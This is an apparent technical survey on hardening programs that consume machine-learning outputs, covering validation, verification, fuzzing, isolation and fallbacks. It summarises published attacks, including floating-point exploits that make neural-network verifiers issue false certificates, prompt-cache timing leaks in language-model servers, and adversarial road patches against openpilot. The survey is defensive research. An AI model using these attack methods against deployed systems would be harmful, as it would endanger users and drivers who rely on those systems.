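Clamping a model's output to a valid range is safer when later code verifies the result. For example, a learned index must clamp its predicted position to the array's bounds, but its local search then checks the result by comparing stored keys.

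If a program rejects out-of-range outputs, an attacker may be able to deny service by causing rejections. One compromise is to clamp small overshoots (up to five pixels, for example), reject larger ones, and count both for each sender. The operator can then stop answering a sender after several bad inputs, as Evtimov and colleagues recommend.

### Values that pass every check

Let $V$ be the set of outputs that the checks accept and $T$, as before, the set of outputs that make the attack work. The attack succeeds if the model returns a value in both sets. For the memory leak, the two sets do not overlap, because $T$ contains only boxes that cross the bottom edge, which the checks reject. The checks therefore stop this attack however well the attacker can steer the detector.

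For the test on `score`, every value in $T$ is also in $V$, so the checks do nothing, just as no range check would have caught Mimikatz's score of +999. The main limit of validation is that it can ensure a number is safe to use as an index or a size, but not that the number is correct or that an attacker didn't choose it.

A programmer can shrink $V$ by using information from outside the model. In a video, for example, a box that jumps across the picture from one frame to the next is suspicious. An attacker who knows this rule can include it in the search, as with preprocessing, so the rule makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

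### Telling a misprediction from an attack

Invariants are facts about the surrounding program that hold in every correct run, whatever the model returns. Research on debloating uses them to decide whether an unexpected event is a model's mistake or an attack.

Large programs contain many functions that a particular run never needs. An attacker who has found a memory error can chain short fragments of this existing code, called gadgets, instead of supplying new code. Debloating disables unneeded functions, which leaves fewer gadgets. Static analysis can find the functions a program might call from a given point, but it has to include every possibility, so it leaves many functions enabled. A learned model can predict a much smaller set while the program runs.

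That model's output is control-sensitive, because it determines which functions are available. If the program calls a function outside the predicted set, either the model was wrong or someone has hijacked the program. *Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating* (2024) separates these cases as follows:

1. Before the program runs, static analysis computes a set for each function, called its "ensue" set, of all the functions that can legally follow it.
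2. At run time, the model predicts which functions the program is about to call.
3. If the program calls a function outside the prediction, the framework looks it up in the ensue set.
4. If the function is there, the framework treats the call as a misprediction and lets the program continue. Otherwise, it treats the call as an attack.

Suppose only `read_file` and `report_error` can legally follow `open_file`. If the model predicts `read_file` and the program calls `report_error`, the model was wrong. A call to `run_command` after `open_file` would be an attack.

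The framework slowed the standard SPEC CPU 2017 benchmarks by 8.9% and needed to check only 3.8% of predictions. In later measurements, it slowed the benchmarks by 7.5% and real applications by 3%, and removed about 90% of gadgets. The static analysis adds no delay at run time, but it took hours on the compiler gcc.

In the later experiments, every call that the framework checked was legal, so it raised no false alarms. Those experiments don't show how many attacks it would catch. An attacker who calls functions only in a legal order would pass the check, just as a manipulated score passes a range check if it stays within the range.

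### Proving a range with interval arithmetic

Run-time checks examine one output at a time, whereas a proof covers all inputs in advance. The simplest way to get a proof is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and uses them to calculate limits on the result.

Take a small network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It uses ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged:

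$$h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2 + 1$$

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $y$ | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 |

If a program uses $y$ as an index into an array of eight elements, the upper limit is fine, but the lower limit allows an index of −1. This is a false alarm because the lower limit was calculated as if $h_1$ could be 0 while $h_2$ is 1. In fact, $h_2$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and then $h_1$ is also 1 and $y$ is 2. The true range of $y$ is 0 to 7, with the minimum at $x_1$ = 0.5 and $x_2$ = 1.

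Interval arithmetic makes this kind of mistake because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, although they depend on the same inputs. For the same reason, tracking each variable separately gave DEBAR's rectangle a negative area. At least in exact arithmetic, the mistake can only make the interval too wide, so if the computed interval lies within the array's bounds, no input in the stated range can produce an out-of-bounds index. In a deep network, however, the intervals often grow with each layer until they are too wide to prove anything.

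### Tighter bounds and their scale

A better method keeps each limit as a formula in the inputs, so that terms can cancel. A ReLU is never smaller than one sixth of its argument, so $h_1 \ge (2x_1 - x_2)/6$. The argument of the other ReLU lies between −1 and 1, where a straight line joining its end values gives $h_2 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2$. Putting both into the formula for $y$ gives

$$y \;\ge\; \frac{2x_1 - x_2}{2} - (x_1 + x_2) + 1 \;=\; 1 - 1.5\,x_2 \;\ge\; -0.5$$

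Any fraction from 0 to 1 would have been valid in place of one sixth, and a verifier can search for the one that gives the best limit. Here one sixth is the best, but its limit of −0.5 still triggers a warning if the program rounds down.

A verifier can get the exact range by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU's input is negative. Within each case, $y$ is a linear formula.

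| $2x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $y$ | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | At most 0 | $1$ | 1 |
| At least 0 | At most 0 | $6x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ | 1 |
| At most 0 | At least 0 | $3 - 2x_1 - 2x_2$ | 0 |
| At least 0 | At least 0 | $4x_1 - 5x_2 + 3$ | 0 |

No case goes below 0, so the negative index can't occur. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, and 50 ReLUs may produce more than 10¹⁵ cases. For the most popular kinds of network and property, finding an exact answer is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

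Practical verifiers combine the two methods. Tsao and Talbot write in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that most of the best ones calculate limits layer by layer and, where the limits are too loose, split the problem into cases.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for some properties, such verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons (units like $h_1$). Networks with more than a few million are still difficult to verify. Another approach needs less computation. It calculates a single Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes, and certifies an input if the winning class leads every other class by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed change. This takes milliseconds,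 and recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters.

These results mostly concern robustness, meaning that small changes to one given picture do not alter its class. A proof about an index has to cover every picture an uploader might send, a much larger set, so the proven limits will usually be looser. The sizes quoted for robustness therefore probably overstate what verifiers can do for an index.

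### Specifications from the surrounding system

Proving that an output stays within a simple range is often unnecessary, because a couple of comparisons at run time give the same protection with almost no overhead. Proof is more useful when the program has no fast way to test the output. For example, a learned index requires a limit on how far a record's true position can be from the predicted one, but the program can't measure that distance until it has found the record.

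In 2021, systems researchers proposed training networks against specifications of this kind. For the keys 10, 20, …, 100 and an error bound of one position, part of the specification could be

$$20 \le k < 30 \;\Rightarrow\; 1 \le f(k) \le 3$$

with a similar line for each of the other gaps. Checking only the stored keys would be easier, but it would leave out the numbers between them. A user may ask for all records from 27 upwards, and a network that is accurate at 20 and 30 can still be far off at 27.

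One way to train such a network is to alternate training with verification. The verifier looks for a key that breaks the specification, the developer adds that key to the training data, and training resumes. The process may never finish, since the network may be too small to satisfy the specification or the verifier too weak to prove it. If it does finish, the proof applies only to the current records. Inserting one key at the beginning moves every later record by one position, so an attacker who can insert keys could force the owner to keep repeating the work.

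### Proofs that fail in floating point

Most verifiers prove facts about networks that compute with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after nearly every operation. Manino and colleagues demonstrate the difference with SoftSign, the function $x/(|x|+1)$. Its value never falls as $x$ rises in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for 15.00000286. A learned index that relies on predictions never decreasing as keys increase could therefore fail even if a verifier had correctly proved that property for exact arithmetic.

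In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard turned the difference into an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier designed to give exact answers:

1. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its class.
2. They used the verifier to find the changed picture that came closest to being misclassified.
3. They added tiny random changes, staying within the allowed limits, until rounding in the real network tipped the result.

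They tried this on 64 pictures with five ways of running the same network, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method of computing convolutions, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, did not certify any of the 32 darkened pictures Jia and Rinard gave it. But it failed when the attacker could also design the network, because they could then make the decision so close to a tie that rounding determined the result. Such an attacker could be a supplier whose customer accepts a model because a verifier has approved it.

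*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether Lipschitz certificates are cautious enough to remain valid despite rounding errors. In three ordinarily trained image networks, it found false certificates only for input changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search of ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual limits on input changes.

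The result changed when he altered the weights to add a million to every value leaving the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 3.3 and then subtracting it gives 3.3125.

The altered network recognised 98.33% of handwritten digits, down from 98.40%. It still certified 9,549 test pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar alterations to the two other networks, using larger constants, produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the total.

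Researchers have proposed several replies to the objection:

- **A safety margin.** The developer proves robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, because a hostile supplier can scale the numbers until rounding exceeds any fixed margin.
- **A proven limit on rounding.** Murray's own certifier calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and demands a correspondingly larger lead. It rejected every certificate that his search had refuted, and it gave up few correct ones except on a set of small photographs. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that implements it does not, and it assumes that each operation rounds separately in the standard way.
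- **Whole-number networks.** If the network uses only integers, the verifier can model its arithmetic exactly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, do this for networks on processors that have only integer arithmetic.
- **Reproducible libraries.** *TAO* (2025) notes that GPU software may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run. Libraries that fix the order remove this uncertainty but are slower and take more engineering work.
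- **Verifying the code itself.** A software verifier can analyse the C program that runs the network, with its real number formats. In principle, it could also check the conversion to an integer and the array access.

Software verification, the last option, would suit control-sensitive code best, but it is the least ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on a benchmark of 912 examples, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the right verdict on 11% of the examples and the wrong one on 3%, so roughly a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. The verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, though they have improved since the first version of the benchmark appeared.

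The objection doesn't affect a run-time range check, which tests the number the processor actually produced. A proof over real numbers is therefore a poor reason to remove the check.

### Finding missing checks

A static analyser can find unchecked sinks by following data through the code, if the developer marks model outputs as untrusted. Otherwise, it may stop tracking the data at the call to the model, because the model often runs in a compiled library, on a GPU or on another server. The developer also lists the functions that make a value safe, such as a clamp. For the original cropping program, the analyser would report paths from `detector` to the allocation, both loops, the picture index and the handler table.

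Other tools label data while the program runs and report any labelled value that reaches a sink. It is more useful to label the model's outputs than the uploaded picture. Nearly every output of a neural network depends on nearly every pixel, so a tester would learn little from labels on the picture.

Sanitizers are extra checks that a compiler inserts for testing. AddressSanitizer detects many out-of-bounds accesses by putting a forbidden zone around each buffer. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can report a floating-point value that doesn't fit into an integer, but in GCC the developer has to turn on this check (`float-cast-overflow`) separately.

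AddressSanitizer can miss an out-of-bounds access when an attacker controls the index, because an index that is far enough off can point past the redzone into another valid buffer. It also reports nothing when a crop extends past the right edge of an image, because the bytes being read are still inside the image's buffer.

Labels and sanitizers are useful only if a test makes the program use a bad value. The easiest way is to replace the detector with a stand-in that returns whatever the tester chooses, such as NaN, infinity, −1, 640 or a box that crosses the bottom edge. The tester then doesn't need to find a picture that produces these values. Some of the resulting crashes may be impossible with the real detector, but adding a check to the code is usually easier than proving that they can't happen.

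### Steered fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. It normally misses wrong branches, because the program doesn't crash when it takes one. Stevens and colleagues solved this with a method they call steered fuzzing. They used the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, which favours alterations that make the program execute new code, and modified the program under test in two places:

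1. While the program decodes the picture, a handler turns any crash into a normal exit, so the fuzzer ignores it.
2. After the model's decision, an added line crashes the program on purpose if the outcome is wrong.

To test OpenCV, an image-processing library, the researchers started a fuzzer from a photograph of a person and made the program crash if it found no face. After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a file that Google Photos displayed as a clear face but OpenCV decoded incorrectly, so the detector missed the face. The method worked in all five trials.

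They found seven bugs in total and disclosed five to the developers:

| Software | Flaw | Possible effect | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption while processing a picture | Running the attacker's code | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Memory corruption while processing a picture | Denial of service | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Incorrect decoding of some valid pictures | Missed face | None |
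| libarchive, which unpacks file archives | Memory corruption from a damaged archive | Running the attacker's code | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur, which groups malware by behaviour | Missing bounds check | Wrong grouping | None |

The Malheur flaw let an attacker submit a file that overwrote the stored measurements of other people's files, which could change how the program grouped them. The demonstration worked only when address randomisation, a standard defence against memory attacks, was turned off.

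All five flaws affect code that prepares the model's input, so they don't show that a steered output can corrupt memory. The method also applies to outputs. In the cropping program, a tester could add a deliberate crash wherever `y + h` exceeds 480. The fuzzer would probably be slow to find a picture that triggers the crash, because it looks for newly executed code and a neural network runs nearly the same instructions for every picture. A gradient search, like the one in GRIST, can measure how close each attempt came to triggering it.

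Stevens and colleagues also tested a simple filter that rejects any picture a second image library can't open. It stopped all but 7 of the 3,197 pictures that crashed OpenCV, a miss rate of 0.22% (the paper prints 0.0022%). The altered photograph of a face got through because it was a valid picture.

The three flaws that allowed code execution or denial of service received CVE numbers. The bugs that only led to wrong results did not, and the developers marked many of them "WONTFIX".

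## Isolating the model and falling back to ordinary code

Checks can keep a number inside an array's bounds, but they can't make it correct, and programmers forget some of them. Designers can plan for both failures. Isolating the risky code limits how far damage spreads, and falling back from the model to ordinary code limits the harm from a bad prediction.

### What each boundary contains

In a memory-safe language such as Java or Rust, the cropping program stops with an error when the loop reaches row 480, and the memory beyond the picture stays private. But the request still fails, and the whole server may stop if the programmer doesn't catch the error. A crop that extends past the right edge usually causes no error, because its indexes are still inside the picture's array.

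An operating system gives each process its own memory, so a bad read in a separate cropping process can reach only what that process holds, and a crash leaves the rest of the server running. If the process handles many users' pictures in turn, it may still hold parts of earlier ones, which a bad read could leak. Using a new process for each picture avoids this.

A sandbox can provide similar isolation within a single process. In software-based fault isolation, the compiler adds instructions that confine every memory access to one region. A simple method keeps only the lowest 32 bits of each address and adds them to the region's starting point, so every access lands within 4 gibibytes of that point, whatever index the model produces. WebAssembly, a format browsers use to run untrusted code, applies the same idea. A bad index can still damage data inside the sandbox.

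Quotas limit how much of a resource a component can use, rather than what it can access. A box of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 2.5 billion bytes, so under a quota of 500 million bytes the allocation fails at once. The quota has to cover the right resource. A limit on processor time would not have stopped the evolved programs that slept forever, because they used none while sleeping. A quota also protects only the rest of the system, not the component it limits. When Schuster and colleagues crashed a server through the learned index ALEX, a quota would have kept the server's other programs running, but everyone using the index would still have lost it.

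| Boundary | Reading row 480 | Box of 50,000 by 50,000 | Wrong class with a valid handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Error instead of a leak | May exhaust memory | Handler runs |
| Separate process | Leak limited to that process | May exhaust the machine | Handler runs |
| Sandbox | Leak limited to its region | Limited by the region's size | Handler runs |
| Time and memory quotas | No effect | Stops early | Handler runs |

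The last column is the same in every row because each boundary lets a plausible wrong value through as an ordinary result. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues) describes the same problem with browser libraries, where an application can isolate a library perfectly and still be compromised by trusting its output.

RLBox uses the programming language's types to mark values from the sandbox as tainted, and a program that uses one won't compile until the programmer supplies a check. If the detector were behind such an interface, the cropping program's missing check would cause a compile error. But the compiler can't verify that the check is adequate, so it would accept one that compares `y` with 480 and ignores `h`.

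### Splitting up a machine-learning framework

*FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of process isolation on programs built with OpenCV, Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Its running example is a program that grades photographed answer sheets. A student submits a malformed picture that exploits a bug in OpenCV's loading function and overwrites the coordinates of the answer boxes, so the program reads every student's answer of B as an A.

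Running all of OpenCV in one separate process would protect the coordinates, but a bug in one function could still corrupt the data of every other OpenCV function. Running each function in its own process is safer but much slower. With that setup, grading one 1.7-megabyte picture took 203 transfers between processes, which copied 355 megabytes.

FreePart's compromise is to sort the library functions into four groups, which load, process, display and store data. Each group gets its own process, and a fifth process runs the application's own code. The system adds three further restrictions:

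- When the program moves from one stage to the next, protected data from the earlier stage becomes read-only. The answer coordinates are therefore read-only by the time OpenCV opens the student's picture.
- Each process may make only the requests to the operating system that its functions need. The loading and processing groups can't write to disk or send data over the network.
- A crashed process can restart while the application keeps running.

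Ahad and colleagues tested 23 applications with attacks built from 18 known vulnerabilities. FreePart stopped all of the attacks and slowed the applications by 3.68% on average. It delays copying data until another process needs it, and without that delay the slowdown was 9.7%. Splitting the grading program's functions into five groups instead of four increased the average overhead by a factor of 1.4, because the split could separate two drawing functions that share a lot of data in a frequently run loop.

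In another test, the attacker sent a malformed image to a drone that follows an object. Without FreePart, the whole program crashed and the drone would have fallen. With FreePart, only the loading process crashed, and the user could still land the drone.

These results are about bugs in the library, not steered outputs. Ahad and colleagues exclude adversarial examples and flaws in the application's own code. The cropping program's faulty loop is application code, so FreePart would run it in the main process, next to the data it is meant to protect. Ahad and colleagues also concede that an attacker who has taken over the loading process can corrupt the data it passes on, and they compare this to supplying a crafted input. In this way, a hijacked loader might return another user's picture as if it were the attacker's own, without using the network.

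To limit the harm from a coordinate that an attacker has steered, the designer would have to move the isolation boundary to enclose the code that uses the coordinate. The only sensitive data inside the boundary should be the current user's picture.

A later design, *Isolating high performance ML workloads* (2026), separates clients by running each one's program logic as WebAssembly. This is meant to run inside a confidential virtual machine, which shields its memory from the computer's owner, but the poster lists that integration as future work. Programs refer to large arrays by a handle, so the data doesn't have to be copied into and out of the sandbox. One motivation for the design is the limits of graphics hardware, since Nvidia's H100 can be divided into at most seven isolated parts.

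### Keeping users apart

Putting users in separate sandboxes doesn't help if all their data goes through one shared model, as the timing leaks in shared databases showed. A designer can give each user a separate model, batch or cache, and each choice has different drawbacks.

Separate models use more memory than a shared one. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters at two bytes each, so each copy takes up 93 gigabytes. If the second copy ran in its own worker process, a crash like the one in vLLM would interrupt service for only half the users. Copies of a learned index or optimiser are small, but each has less data to learn from.

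Running each user's requests in a separate batch slows the server. Suppose one pass through a model takes 20 milliseconds, almost all of it spent moving weights. With 32 users in the batch, the server produces 1,600 tokens a second, but with a separate pass for each user it produces only 50 in total. Separation prevents one user's tokens from influencing another's expert routing, but it would be too slow for most services to use for everyone. Batching by customer organisation would be faster, and only colleagues' tokens could then influence a user's routing.

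Caches can also leak information about users' prompts. Many language-model servers save their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. An attacker who gets an unusually fast reply can then infer that somebody has already sent that text. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but the server has to repeat work. If 100 users' prompts all begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the server processes those tokens once with a shared cache, but processes 200,000 tokens in total with separate caches. The operator can reasonably share cached results for its own instructions and keep the results for user-written text separate.

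### Search from a predicted position

Isolation doesn't make a slow prediction any faster. For that, the program needs an ordinary algorithm to fall back on, and research on learning-augmented algorithms asks how much the combination can cost. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, survey the field up to September 2026. They use three measures:

- **Consistency** is the cost when the prediction is exactly right, relative to the best possible cost.
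- **Robustness** is the highest relative cost for any prediction at all, including one chosen by an attacker.
- **Smoothness** describes how the cost grows with the prediction's error in between.

An ordinary binary search through a million sorted records checks at most 20 of them. The program can instead start at the predicted position and use ALEX's exponential search, which doubles its distance from the prediction with each check. If the prediction is off by $\eta$ positions, with $\eta$ at least 2, this takes at most $2\lceil \log_2 \eta \rceil + 1$ checks.

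| Error in the prediction | Looks, at most | With a fallback after five looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 25 |
| 999,999 | 41 | 25 |

The plain version is faster than binary search for errors up to 512 positions and takes about twice as long at worst. In the last column, the program switches to an ordinary binary search of the whole array if it hasn't reached the key after looking 8 positions away. An attacker can then add at most five looks to the ordinary search. However, the search is slower when the prediction is slightly wrong, since an error of 10 now takes 25 looks instead of nine.

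This comparison is with binary search because the best possible search would check only one position, and no fixed number of checks is enough for every array. Zhao and colleagues likewise keep running-time guarantees for learned indexes separate from the ratios they use for other problems. They also distinguish a fallback from the stored error bound of an index such as the PGM-index. That bound holds for the model the program fitted, whereas a search of the full range finds the record even if the prediction is arbitrary.

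### The price of trusting a prediction

Ski rental is the standard example with exact ratios. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100. Someone who knew the number of skiing days $T$ would pay the smaller of $T$ and 100. Without knowing $T$, the best fixed rule is to buy at about day 100, which never costs more than twice that minimum.

Now a model predicts the number of days. The skier picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where smaller means more trust. If the model predicts at least 100 days, the skier buys on day $100\lambda$. Otherwise, the skier waits until day $100/\lambda$. The ratio to the ideal cost is then at most

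$$\min\left\{\,1 + \frac{1}{\lambda},\;\; 1 + \lambda + \frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)\,\text{OPT}}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is the error in days and OPT is the ideal cost. With $\lambda$ = 1/2, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200. A correct prediction of a long season leads to 49 days of rent plus the purchase, or 149 instead of 100, which is within the consistency bound of 1.5. If the model wrongly predicts a short season, the skier pays for 199 days and then buys, for a total of 299. The robustness bound is 3.

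An attacker who controls the prediction can make the skier pay nearly three times the lowest possible cost, whereas ignoring the model would have limited the cost to twice that minimum. Trusting the prediction more, by lowering $\lambda$, raises the worst-case cost, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0. Programs face the same decision when they choose how long to keep an idle machine running before they shut it down and have to restart it later.

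If following the model can do unlimited harm, tossing a coin to choose between the model and the safe rule doesn't solve the problem, because the code still follows the model half the time.

### Proved guarantees and operational safeguards

Zhao and colleagues count only a proved bound as a guarantee, and of the eight learned systems or types of system they compare, only the PGM-index has one. The others have test results, and some also have sensible precautions. Autopilot, which sets how much memory and processor time programs at Google may use, has limits and changes its settings gradually. The query optimiser BAO can choose only from a fixed set of hints. These precautions rule out some bad decisions, but nobody has proved how bad the remaining ones can be.

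Caching shows how much extra work a proof takes. When a cache is full, the program has to discard an item, ideally the one whose next use is furthest away. A model can predict those times, but blindly following wrong predictions can cause arbitrarily many more misses than the ideal choices would. Switching to an ordinary rule halfway also causes more misses, because the two rules would have kept different items and the program has to replace them.

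A method called Guard deals with this for certain learned caching rules. When the predictions are right, it has the fewest misses possible. Otherwise, its expected number of misses is at most $2H_{k-1} + 2$ times that minimum, where $k$ is the number of items the cache holds and $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. For a cache of 100 items, this factor is about 12.4, compared with about 5.2 for the best rule without predictions. Guard therefore limits the damage an attacker can do, but the limit is higher than the owner would have had without the model. The proof doesn't count the time spent computing predictions.

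Guarantees for separate components don't simply multiply when a designer connects them. One component's output changes the problem the next one has to solve, so even perfect consistency in each part doesn't ensure a good result for the whole. Zhao and colleagues give conditions under which some bounds carry over, but the designer has to prove them for the particular system.

These measures limit the harm from a bad prediction, but they depend on having an ordinary algorithm that gives an acceptable answer. Search and caching have such algorithms. Object detection and malware scanning often don't, which is why people trained models for them. Evtimov and colleagues found that many uses lacked even a simple rule for responding safely to an invalid input. They recommend surrounding the model with separate defences, which engineers can update faster than the model itself, and having several models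 check each other. An attacker then has to fool all of them at once, which is probably harder, but this safeguard gives no guarantee about the worst case.

### A limiter between the network and the car

In a moving vehicle, stopping may be dangerous, so designers limit what the model's output can do physically. openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai, uses a neural network to plan a car's path from camera images. openpilot's commands reach the car through a separate microcontroller, whose firmware contains no neural network and does not receive the images. The firmware checks every steering, acceleration and braking message and discards any that break its rules. It blocks all of these messages until the driver switches the system on, and again when the driver brakes.

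In 2025, the firmware's usual limits were 2 m/s² for speeding up and 3.5 m/s² for braking. The steering limits restrict the steering force or angle and how quickly it may change, and they vary between cars because the steering hardware does. comma.ai's safety policy refers to ISO 11270, a standard for lane-keeping systems, which allows a sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s² that builds up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The limits are meant to give an attentive driver time to take over.

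That time is short. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres on each side, and at the standard's limits it crosses the line after about 1.1 seconds. Braking at the limit for three seconds slows a car from 108 to about 70 km/h, which may cause a rear-end collision. The limiter has no data on where the lane or the other cars are, so it can't distinguish either manoeuvre from a necessary one.

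Researchers have attacked openpilot within this margin. In 2021, a team led by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, designed road patches that look like dirt and mislead the network about the lane. In tests based on recorded drives, the car left its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average, less time than a typical driver needs to react. In 2022, researchers at the University of Virginia and William & Mary altered openpilot's commands in a simulator, staying within the permitted limits and timing the changes to do the most harm. More than four in five of these attacks led to a hazardous situation, nearly always without a warning to the driver.

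The limiter is still worth having because it rules out a sudden full turn of the wheel, whatever the network returns, and its code is small enough to test thoroughly. But it can't keep the car in its lane, so the driver remains the fallback.

### Replacing vulnerable code with a network

*Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) proposes the reverse arrangement, with a neural network as the fallback for ordinary code. Drones and other robotic vehicles mostly run software written in C and C++, where an attacker can exploit a memory error to take control. Existing defences can detect such an attack but typically respond by stopping the program, which causes a drone in flight to fall.

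Chameleon divides the vehicle's software into 12 to 26 compartments, each for one task. Before deployment, it records each compartment's inputs and outputs on more than 100 trips per vehicle and trains a small network to imitate that compartment. The original code runs until a monitor detects a memory attack. The monitor then disables the compromised compartment and sends its inputs to the network trained to imitate it.

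Each network has about 230,000 parameters and takes up about 220 kilobytes. It does arithmetic on a fixed number of input values, with no lengths or pointers that an attacker could supply. Salehi and Pattabiraman acknowledge that the library that runs the network may have its own memory bugs, but the original exploit is unlikely to work on it.

The recovery test used five simulated trips in which an attacker exploited a planted buffer overflow. A trip succeeded if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination, a threshold based on the error of ordinary satellite positioning.

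| Response to the attack | Average distance from destination | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 7.8 m | 5 of 5 |
| Gecko, which returns default values | 48.2 m | 0 of 5 |
| None | 271 m | 0 of 5 |

Simple fallbacks can fail, as Gecko's did. Gecko's default velocity included a vertical component from the start of the trip, which sometimes made the vehicle climb before it landed. Gecko also allows hand-written replacements, which might do better, but the comparison covered only the automatic version.

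False alarms appear to do little harm. When a network replaced healthy code on ten further trips, the vehicles ended an average of 5.4 metres from their destinations. On three real vehicles, Chameleon added 8.5% to the processor load without delaying any task past its deadline.

The margin under attack was thin, since the worst of the five trips ended 9.6 metres away. That distance also doesn't describe the path taken, and a few metres matter more beside a building than over a field. The researchers tested recovery only in simulation. On a real rover, they confirmed only that the attack could work.

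A bigger concern is that, after the switch, the rest of the software uses the network's outputs exactly as it used the original compartment's. An attacker can no longer hijack the program through the old bug but can keep sending corrupted inputs, and Salehi and Pattabiraman accept that these may degrade the outputs. They exclude attacks on the network itself from their scope. Such attacks look feasible because the two autopilots they tested are open source. An attacker could record trips, train a similar network and search for inputs that push the vehicle off course. The average of 7.8 metres therefore doesn't limit what a deliberate steering attack could achieve.

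If another compartment uses one of the network's outputs as an index or a length, that use also recreates the kind of sink that caused the original problem. The network's last layer is linear, so it does not itself limit the output's range. In the standard form of this network, however, the recurrent layers return values between −1 and 1 for any ordinary input, so interval arithmetic can at least give a finite limit on the output.

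The limit is probably loose. The last recurrent layer has 128 units, followed by layers of 64 and 32 units and then the outputs. If the weights average 0.1 in size and the constants are zero, the largest possible value grows from 1 to 12.8, then to about 82 and finally to about 262. That would give little protection for an output that normally ranges from −1 to 1. Ordinary range checks on the network's outputs and a limiter on the motors would restrict the attacker much more. Even with these, a drone could still fly smoothly to the wrong place.
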